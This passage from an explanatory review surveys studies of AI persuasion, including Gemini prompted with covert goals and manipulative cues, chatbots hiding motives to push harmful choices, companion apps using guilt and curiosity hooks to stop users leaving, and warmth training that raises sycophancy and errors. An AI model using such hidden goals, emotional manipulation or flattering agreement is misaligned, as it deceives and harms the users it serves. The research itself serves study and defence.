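| Finance | Asked for a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance | Invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
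| Health | Switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Asked for a health adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health | Gave up bonus for a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini was most effective in finance. With manipulative cues, the odds that someone would switch funds were 3.4 times as high as with the cards, compared with 2.1 times for switching sides on policy and 1.4 times for switching supplements. Behaviour changed less than beliefs. Both versions of Gemini clearly outperformed the cards at getting people to sign petitions and to invest their bonus, but the other differences in behaviour could be due to chance. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, although participants thought they were risking or giving up real money.

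The cards partly explain the health results. The finance cards gave analysts' arguments, while the health cards gave short customer reviews, such as one saying that a pill had worked within two hours. The health cards strengthened the preferences of 58% of people, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Gemini was therefore competing with anecdotes about health, a subject on which Freling and colleagues found them particularly persuasive. Participants also rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

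Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons pooled the AI groups with the people who only read cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to the tasks and are weaker evidence that some populations are easier for an AI to manipulate.

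### Why more cues did not mean more success

A language model searched all of Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt were the most common. At 8.8% per reply, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue if cues appeared independently in each reply. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share may be lower.

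Asking Gemini to be manipulative more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues on policy questions but had no clear effect on beliefs or behaviour. The correlations for individual cues suggest one reason. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when Gemini disparaged another group or cast doubt on the sources around them. If a prompt increases all of these cues, their effects on beliefs could offset each other. No cue was clearly associated with behaviour.

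These correlations don't prove that fear and guilt put people off. The individual cues weren't randomly assigned, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting its arguments. The cues that seemed to work may likewise reflect people's existing views, since a person who already distrusts the media may invite the model to agree.

Errors in detecting the cues would also hide a real relationship, because random errors weaken any correlation between cues and outcomes. The judging model was correct on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. Even the experts agreed only weakly with the model on the difficult cases.

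Another explanation is that both versions of Gemini had plenty of ordinary arguments. If most of the persuasion came from those, as the experiments on information density suggest, adding a frightening sentence to every third reply would make little difference. The study had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of Gemini's advantage over the cards came from its goal and how much from a conversation that answers questions.

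Telling the chatbot to manipulate people sometimes had an effect. In health, it raised the share of people who switched supplements by 14 percentage points compared with the covert goal alone, and in finance it strengthened the existing preferences of more people. The researchers did not count manipulative cues in either subject, so the extra success could have come from the cues or from a more forceful chatbot. Participants in the health experiments rated the version with manipulative cues as more knowledgeable and helpful.

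*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, gives the example of an AI that uses fear to push someone into a bad health decision. Fear appeals were common in the study's policy conversations, but the study provides no evidence that they were what changed people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues still consider these appeals harmful even when they fail, because they are attempts to bypass a person's reasoning.

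### A hidden goal and worse decisions

The Google DeepMind study could not show whether Gemini led people to make bad decisions, because neither supplement was the right choice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used scenarios with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included paying for more than the person needed. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with another person, the harmful options were disengaging, venting and self-blame.

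The researchers assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots. The first was neutral and tried to help the user, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option (financial) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional) | Noticed signs of a hidden motive (financial) |
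|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The figures in the first column come from the paper's results section. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, which would make the gap somewhat smaller but still large.

The list of tactics added no measurable effect, but with about 40 people in each group, chance could hide a difference of 10 points or more. The chatbot also made little use of the darker tactics. It used guilt in 2.4% of its replies about money and 5.1% of those about emotional problems, while it tried to make the user feel good in 29.8% and 45.8%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hidden goals and pleasantness than about fear or guilt.

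In the financial scenarios, more people noticed signs of a hidden motive when the chatbot had the tactics, which may have offset the tactics' benefit. Most users still found both manipulative chatbots helpful. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people spending their own money might check a recommendation before acting on it.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest evidence of emotional appeals in products people use comes from AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, chatting briefly with a character before saying it was leaving.

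On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used one. This suggests that the behaviour results from design or training and is avoidable in companion chatbots. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot implied that it would suffer if the user left, or hinted at something the user would miss.

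To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the apps.

| Jessie's reply | Messages the person then sent | Seconds the person stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.6 | 98 |
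| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 1.6 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you") | 0.9 | 42 |

All five messages kept people talking, but the guilt message had the weakest effect. Neither the guilt people reported nor enjoyment explained why they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages in response to all five. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as they might be with a person.

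The most effective message withholds a piece of information, and people stay to find out what it is, so it hardly appeals to an emotion in the usual sense. Some of its advantage over the polite farewell may come from ordinary conversational manners, because the farewell gave people no question to answer. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the message worked just as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on a long relationship. Appeals to guilt might, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could respond very differently from a stranger in a paid study.

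Users also object to some tactics more than others. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the guilt message and 74 after the restraint message. It was 43 after the fear-of-missing-out message, no worse than after the neutral farewell. A company that tested these messages for both engagement and complaints would therefore tend to keep the fear-of-missing-out message, even though participants recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

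### When emotional language backfires

The companion experiments measured how long people stayed, so they provide little evidence about whether emotional language makes a claim more believable. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) showed true and false climate statements to 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Some statements were plain, and others used one of seven persuasion techniques. Loaded language and name-calling were the most emotional. The rest were appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, casting doubt, presenting only two options, and phrases that shut down discussion, such as "It's that simple."

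Overall, the persuasion techniques slightly reduced agreement, mainly because people agreed less with the true statements. Name-calling and phrases that shut down discussion reduced agreement with both true and false statements. According to JRC's *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, a summary from the European Commission's research centre, the techniques had no clear average effect on false statements. However, appeals to authority and the two-options technique made false statements more convincing.

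The appeal to authority is only partly a matter of framing. Telling people that "renowned climate scientists" are confident in a false statement adds a second false claim, and anyone who believes that claim has a good reason to agree with the statement. The appeal adds little to true statements, because most people already assume that scientists accept them. True and false statements also started from different levels of agreement. 92% of the sample agreed that climate change is happening, so agreement with true statements had more room to fall than to rise.

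The experiment used deliberately blunt wording, and a language model can be subtler. But the result for true statements fits with Vijaykumar's *The clickbait paradox*, in which 203 adults rated mock social media posts. A sensational style made posts seem less truthful and credible, and the effect was larger for accurate posts than for false ones. People with lower news literacy were more likely to find the sensational posts credible, so the style may work on them even though it lowers credibility on average.

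The closest comparison between emotion and logic in AI-written arguments comes from the large British study, in which the information prompt outperformed the storytelling prompt. The information prompt also produced far more checkable claims, so this result doesn't show that emotion itself made the stories weaker.

Muser Press' *Emotional climate messages motivate more action* (2026) reports a University of Geneva meta-analysis of 71 publications covering 216,033 people. Storytelling and messages that inspired awe at nature increased climate-related intentions, behaviour and policy support more than messages that focused on scientific evidence. The overall effect of climate messages was small, and somewhat smaller in studies that followed open-science standards.

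This conflicts less with the European experiment than it seems to. Bruns and colleagues asked people whether a factual statement was true, and insulting people who disagree is no evidence that it is. The Geneva team looked mostly at whether people would act on a problem that many of them already accepted, and in that case a feeling may motivate them when another fact does not. Similarly, in the petition experiments with AI, information changed attitudes but did comparatively little to get people to sign.

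The effect also depends on which emotion a message appeals to. In the Geneva analysis, messages about individual or collective responsibility, which come closest to an appeal to guilt, had little or no consistent effect and sometimes seemed to provoke resistance. Appeals to guilt were also the least effective at keeping people talking to Jessie, and they were associated with less belief change in the conversations with Gemini. However, most of the climate experiments tested a single message, so they can't show how people respond to a campaign or chatbot that repeatedly appeals to the same emotion.

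## Appeals to identity and values

A message that makes readers feel responsible for a problem is partly about what kind of people they are. Identity appeals make that link directly. People often run together three techniques in this area: party cues, moral reframing and personalisation. Suppose a government proposes to offer the imaginary winter treatment free in every school. A chatbot could argue for the plan in each way:

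- With a party cue: "95% of your party's members of parliament support this plan."
- With moral reframing, for someone who values loyalty and tradition: "We look after our own. Keeping this infection out of our schools protects the grandparents at home too."
- With personalisation: "You work mornings and the clinic is 40 minutes away. Under this plan, your daughter would have the treatment at school and you wouldn't lose a day's pay."

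A party cue signals that people who share the listener's values support a policy, but gives no reason for the policy itself. Following the cue can be a sensible shortcut, though it may also work through loyalty. Moral reframing does give a reason, chosen to appeal to the listener's values instead of the speaker's. In personalisation, which campaigners call microtargeting, the persuader uses data about a person to pick the facts, arguments or tone that should work best. These could include a party cue or a moral argument. Personalisation differs from simply agreeing with what the user already believes.

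### Party cues and policy content

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with subsidies for housing and day care, and was at least as generous as any real American programme. The other paid $250 a month and stopped after 18 months. Some students read that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan, while others read the reverse. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

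| Students and plan | Own party in favour | Other party in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, strict plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 6.13 | 2.38 |
| Conservatives, strict plan | 4.86 | 3.00 |

Both groups supported whichever plan their party backed. They could tell the plans apart, because liberals in a second experiment who read nothing about the parties preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. Yet the students said the details of the proposal had shaped their opinion more (5.71 out of 7) than the views of typical Democrats or Republicans had (3.25).

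The report also quoted politicians giving reasons, so the students may have responded to arguments as well as to the cue. Cohen dropped the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals. Support for the generous plan was 5.20 without party information and 4.07 among those who read that Democrats opposed it, so the cue affected support even without the quoted arguments.

In an experiment on a job-training programme, liberal students who read that Democrats opposed the programme remembered as many details as other students and listed as many thoughts about it, so the cue did not make them put in less effort. But the description was vague about the work and wages, and these students were more likely to imagine menial work and less likely to imagine good wages. This suggests that a party cue can change what people believe about a policy as well as how they judge it.

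Cohen's largest experiment had only 79 students, chosen for their strong views. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, ran a much larger test with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Participants gave their opinions on five of 24 policy issues. Beforehand, they saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither. With these four groups, support for the leader's position can be written as

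$$\text{support} = a + b\,\text{cue} + c\,\text{message} + d\,(\text{cue} \times \text{message})$$

where "cue" and "message" are 1 for people who saw them and 0 for everyone else. If party loyalty closed people's minds, an opposing message would do less once they knew their leader's view, and *d* would cancel part of *c*. Cues did change opinions, often by more than the messages did. But the researchers found no evidence that a cue meaningfully weakened a message. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand and Tappin describe partisans as treating the two as separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under further checks.

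The findings are mostly compatible, because a party cue can outweigh an argument without making people ignore it. They differ on whether content still affects people's views once they know their party's position. One likely reason is that Cohen left students to judge an unfamiliar plan for themselves, while the later messages explained why a position was wrong. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Cognitive Effort and Policy Information on Party Cue Influence* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people policy information weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. A party cue may therefore sway someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar bill more easily than someone who has already read what the bill does.

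The closest AI equivalents to party cues have had little effect. In the large British study of political persuasion, the norms prompt was no more persuasive than the basic prompt. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which matching a model's rhetoric to the reader's party gave no consistent advantage. Neither is quite a party cue, though. A chatbot's remark that "people like you agree" is much weaker evidence of what a group thinks than a leader's statement or a vote count.

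### Arguments in the listener's moral terms

Research on moral reframing usually starts from moral foundations theory. In surveys based on it, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested whether arguments are more persuasive when they match the audience's priorities. According to Stanford News (2015), conservatives found an argument for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it appealed to conservative values than when it appealed to fairness and equality. Reframing also increased support for national health insurance among conservatives and for high military spending among liberals.

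People rarely appeal to their opponents' values without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer asked partisans to write a message that would persuade the other side, fewer than 10% appealed to that side's values. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) gave 249 American liberals two environmental messages and asked which they would use with a conservative audience. Of the participants, 73% chose the message reframed to appeal to conservative values, mainly because they expected it to work. Those who rejected it tended to want to stay true to their own values. A language model will write either version on request, so AI could make moral reframing common.

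It is less clear whether that would change many minds. In a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues, conversations adapted to each person's stated moral values increased support for abortion rights. But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla list several studies in which reframing failed, and one in which it worked only with conservative values. Feinberg and Willer suggest that some of the failed messages may have been badly constructed, for instance because they did not arouse the right moral emotions. That is plausible, but researchers could not refute it if they could recognise a badly constructed message only by its failure.

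The moral reframing prompt's poor result in the British study does not directly contradict Feinberg and Willer, who compared arguments reframed to fit the audience's values with arguments based on the opposing side's values. The British study instead compared the prompt with a model that could use any approach and made more checkable claims. Reframing did better in another AI experiment, by El Baff and colleagues, in which readers rated arguments that a model had rewritten for a liberal or conservative worldview as more effective than the originals. But the originals were ineffective arguments, which any competent rewriting might have improved.

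### What personalisation can add

The choice of comparison matters even more for personalisation. Let τ<sub>i</sub>(*m*) be how far message *m* moves person *i*. Without personal data, the best a persuader can do is send everyone the message with the highest average effect. With perfect knowledge, the persuader could pick the best message for each person. The most that personalisation can add is therefore

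$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[\max_m \tau_i(m)\right] - \max_m \mathbb{E}_i\left[\tau_i(m)\right]$$

This is never negative, but it is zero if the same message works best on everyone. Noels and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should ask which method of personalisation works best, and by how much, instead of whether any can work.

Suppose half of an audience cares most about cost and half about fairness. A message about cost moves the first half by 12 points and the second by 8. A message about fairness moves the first half by 8 points and the second by 11. Sending everyone the cost message moves the audience by an average of 10 points, compared with 11.5 if everyone gets the message that matches their values and 8 if everyone gets the other one. The measured benefit of matching would be 3.5 points in an experiment that compared matched with mismatched messages, but only 1.5 in one that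 compared matched messages with the cost message sent to everyone. If the persuader's data put people in the correct half only 60% of the time, the gain over sending everyone the cost message would shrink to 0.1 points. Below about 57%, personalisation would do worse than sending everyone the cost message.

### Why the AI results conflict

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adapt messages to people's psychological profiles and found that the adapted messages were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no average benefit from microtargeting political messages written by GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and personal data helped the AI but not the human debaters. The table lists these results, as Noels and colleagues describe them, alongside those of the British study.

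| Experiment | Data about the person | Comparison | Outcome | Benefit of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Mismatched or generic messages | Perceived persuasiveness, and some offers to pay or donate | Positive, but weaker for behaviour |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine attributes | A well-written generic message | Support for a policy | None on average |
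| Salvi and colleagues | Basic demographics and political views | Human debaters and an AI without the data | Change in agreement after a debate | Positive for the AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, plus nine other details in some versions | The same approach without the data | Political opinion | +0.43 points |

The British figure pools three methods. In the first, the researchers put the person's initial opinion and written reasons into the model's prompt. In the second, they trained the model on conversations labelled with personal data. In the third, a reward model used the data to choose between replies. The pooled estimate has an interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Asking the model for facts added more than five times as much as personalisation.

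Some of the disagreement probably comes from the comparison groups. Matz and colleagues included mismatched messages, and comparison with these makes personalisation look better than comparison with a strong generic message would. The studies also measure different outcomes. People may recognise that a message suits them, and rate it highly, without changing their minds. In the experiments by Matz and colleagues, personalisation had smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on how persuasive they found the messages.

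The effect of personalisation also depends on the kind of data used. Meguellati and colleagues found that product ads adapted to people's openness to experience improved attitudes and purchase intentions, while ads adapted to neuroticism did not. Knowing a person's age and party may be of little help in predicting which argument for a carbon tax will work on them. People also reveal much of the relevant information themselves in a conversation. The British chatbots could respond to a participant's objections even when the researchers withheld the personal data, so that data had less to add. This may also explain why removing personalisation made no difference in the Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues.

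That explanation does not fit the debates, which were also conversations. The debates mainly compared GPT-4 with human opponents. GPT-4 roughly matched them when it had no personal data and beat them when it did, but even a small improvement could move an AI from matching people to beating them. The British study gives a better estimate for political conversations because it compares AI with AI, covers hundreds of issues, and has far more participants.

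Simulated audiences are a poor substitute for experiments with real people. Doudkin and colleagues found that AI models simulating users predicted a large benefit from personalised chatbots that encouraged greener habits. Among real participants, the personalised chatbots produced no significant change in behaviour compared with non-personalised ones.

### Persuading people without working out what they think

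Personalisation seems to require understanding what the other person knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, works this out before deciding what to say. In each game, the persuader knew nine facts about three policy proposals, and the target was missing four of them. The target at first preferred a rival proposal. Revealing two of the missing facts would win the target over to the persuader's choice, but revealing either of the other two could prevent this.

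Revealing everything therefore fails. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The probability peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. To do better, a persuader has to learn what the target knows and values, then choose what to disclose. In some games the researchers gave the persuader this information, and in others the persuader had to ask for it.

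The researchers ran the game with three kinds of target: a program that responded only to relevant facts and volunteered no information, people paid to act on assigned values, and people acting on their own values. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, information hidden | Humans, information hidden | o3, information shown | Humans, information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
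| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance at persuading the program when it had to ask for information. It did at least as well as human persuaders when the targets were people, although it asked them few questions. When people acted on their own values and the information was hidden, o3 asked an average of 0.6 questions per game about what they knew or wanted and disclosed 5.1 facts. Across both conditions, it persuaded 66% of the people acting on their own values, but the same disclosures would have persuaded the program in only 12% of games.

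People helped o3 by volunteering what they wanted. It also seems to have changed what some of them cared about, for example by arguing that tight safety controls on AI can hide problems. This doesn't necessarily mean it tricked them. In the games with assigned values, people never chose a worse option than the program would have from the same facts, and in 19% of cases they chose a better one.

The poor result against the program may reflect trouble with long plans or uncooperative partners, and newer models may do better. The samples of people were also small. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment because the target's first choice and stated values did not match. When the researchers relaxed those exclusions, the rise from 43% to 94% was no longer statistically clear.

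Even so, that rise suggests a much larger benefit from personal information than the British study's 0.43 points. The information in the game was exactly what the persuader needed, because it covered what the target knew about these proposals and wanted from them. Few campaigns have that information, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversations might, since users tell it about their worries and plans and sometimes explain what changed their minds. Memory could then supply the information that o3 failed to ask for. It could also put people off if the chatbot brought up a private remark to win an argument.

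The personal data in these experiments ranged from a few survey answers to a personality profile or a short written explanation, so the results don't show what a long history would add. They also don't isolate appeals to self-image, such as telling a parent that good parents choose the treatment. An experiment could give the same model the user's own chat history, a stranger's, or none, and then measure a real decision. Comparing the user's own history with none would show what the memory adds. Comparing it with a stranger's would show how much of any benefit comes from accurate knowledge of the user rather than from sounding personal.

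## Warm and validating tone

A chatbot can sound personal just by being friendly, even if it knows nothing about the user. To a parent considering the imaginary winter treatment, it might write, "This sounds like a hard choice, and it's clear how much you care," and then give the three figures. Or it might write, "You're right, this treatment isn't worth the risk." Both replies are kind. The first adds sympathy without changing the facts, but the second endorses a belief that the figures contradict, since treated children end up in hospital less often.

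Developers who want a friendlier chatbot presumably want it to be sympathetic without falsely agreeing with users. Whether that is possible depends on what else a model learns when it learns to be warm.

### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, by training them further on the rewrites so that they learned to write in that style.

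To check that the training had worked, the researchers estimated how much more likely each model's text was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Scores rose sharply in all five models, and human raters also found the trained versions warmer.

The researchers then asked the original and warm versions the same questions. They took 500 each from tests of trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, and 125 from a test of whether a model promotes conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, or about 60% relative to the original rates. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for every test and presumably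 refers to particular models and conditions.)

The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language page of the same title (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

People who ask a chatbot about their health often mention how they feel or what they already think, so the researchers added a sentence of this kind to each question. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

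| Added to the question | Additional errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much the answer matters | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship with the chatbot | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap in accuracy was widest when users were sad or mistaken, so the people most likely to want a comforting chatbot would lose the most accuracy by using one. Users' anger or happiness made no clear difference.

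Only part of the 11 points for false beliefs is sycophancy, because the warm models made more mistakes even when the user expressed no opinion. Let *E* be the error rate on plain questions and *E′* the rate when the user states a false belief. The additional agreement is

$$(E'_{\text{warm}} - E'_{\text{original}}) - (E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{original}}) \approx 11 - 6.8 = 4.2 \text{ points}$$

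where 6.8 is the gap on plain questions in this analysis. More than half of the increase therefore comes from errors that have nothing to do with the user's opinion.

### Is warmth the cause?

Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. These results are evidence against a general loss of ability or a breakdown of safety training.

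Warm answers were shorter than the original models' answers, averaging 734 characters versus 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important control fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. If the conversations or the additional training had caused the harm, it should have appeared in the cold models too.

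The comparison is less reliable for GPT-4o because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version, so training may have changed that version less. A cold style also isn't neutral, since direct, concise answers may suit factual tests, and that advantage could hide damage from the fine-tuning.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of shared ChatGPT conversations, with the replies either rewritten warmly or left unchanged. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

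| Test | Unchanged replies (points lost) | Warm replies (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Trivia | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Medical knowledge | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Training that left the tone unchanged did as much harm as training for warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which is long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

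This is a serious objection, but it may apply mainly to small models. The only model in the Nature study that lost general knowledge was also its smallest, and the cold control used only larger ones. The new study also provides little evidence about sycophancy, because its models already gave the sycophantic answer in 94% to 96% of test cases before any fine-tuning, which left little room for warmth to increase the rate. Settling the matter would require training large models on warm, cold and unchanged versions of the same replies, then testing them on questions from sad and mistaken users.

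Prompting offers another way to separate the effects of warmth from damage caused by fine-tuning, because it involves no further training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in the prompt also raised errors, though the increases were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. When users stated a false belief, the increase reached 14 points in one model. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a similar instruction, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Under the same instruction, Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to reason, but its medical reasoning score halved. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without fine-tuning, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

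The Nature experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. Nobody rated the warm models' answers, and no reward model selected them. The results therefore show that tone and accuracy are linked in these models, but not that preference training caused the link. The models may have learned it from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from earlier preference training, if raters rewarded agreement. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all five models had already been through their developers' training when it began.

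### Do people trust a friendly wrong answer more?

The tests above examine what models write, but not whether readers believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version found the false information more credible. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

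Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style makes this assumption less likely to come to mind. The explanation is plausible. The style may also increase trust in correct answers, which would help people, but the study couldn't test this because every answer in it was false. The study also measured credibility ratings after a single exchange, not whether anyone would act on the advice.

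*The Decision to Verify* (2026) fills some of this gap. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked 199 people six difficult factual questions with four options each. A chatbot suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time, and participants could look things up elsewhere. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones with an enthusiastic opening ("Amazing question!"), emojis and a friendly closing.

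When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (*p* = 0.03). When it was right, the increase was almost as large but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, much as explanations increased reliance on GPT-4o's predictions whether they were right or wrong.

Yet warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. One reason may be that each question had three wrong options, so a person who would have picked a different wrong answer could switch to the chatbot's without lowering their score. The study was also too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

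The same researchers found nearly the opposite in an experiment on persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people consider a budget for flood defences in a fictional city. Experts recommended the budget, and a chatbot then argued against their assessment, using the same prepared arguments in every condition. Adding praise and emojis to the neutral version made it less persuasive. In every condition, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and tone had no detectable effect on those decisions.

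People looking up a fact may have little to judge an answer by except how it sounds, whereas people in the flood experiment had arguments to weigh. Praise may also seem more suspicious from a chatbot that is contradicting experts. These explanations are guesses, but the two results make it hard to argue that warmth always persuades.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with an adviser's success in changing people's answers to reasoning questions. This is only a correlation, and advisers may find it easier to flatter people who are already starting to agree with them.

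Their main result was that feedback helped people tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the advice 67% of the time if the assistant had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less than the one that was always right. Someone who asks a friendly chatbot about symptoms or investments may wait months for feedback or never get it.

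### Being told you were right

People ask chatbots many questions that no reference book can answer, such as whether they treated a friend badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of exchange, in which chatbots flatter users by endorsing what they did.

A study of 11 leading models found that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

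Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much difference the flattering reply made on a scale from 1 to 7.

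| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
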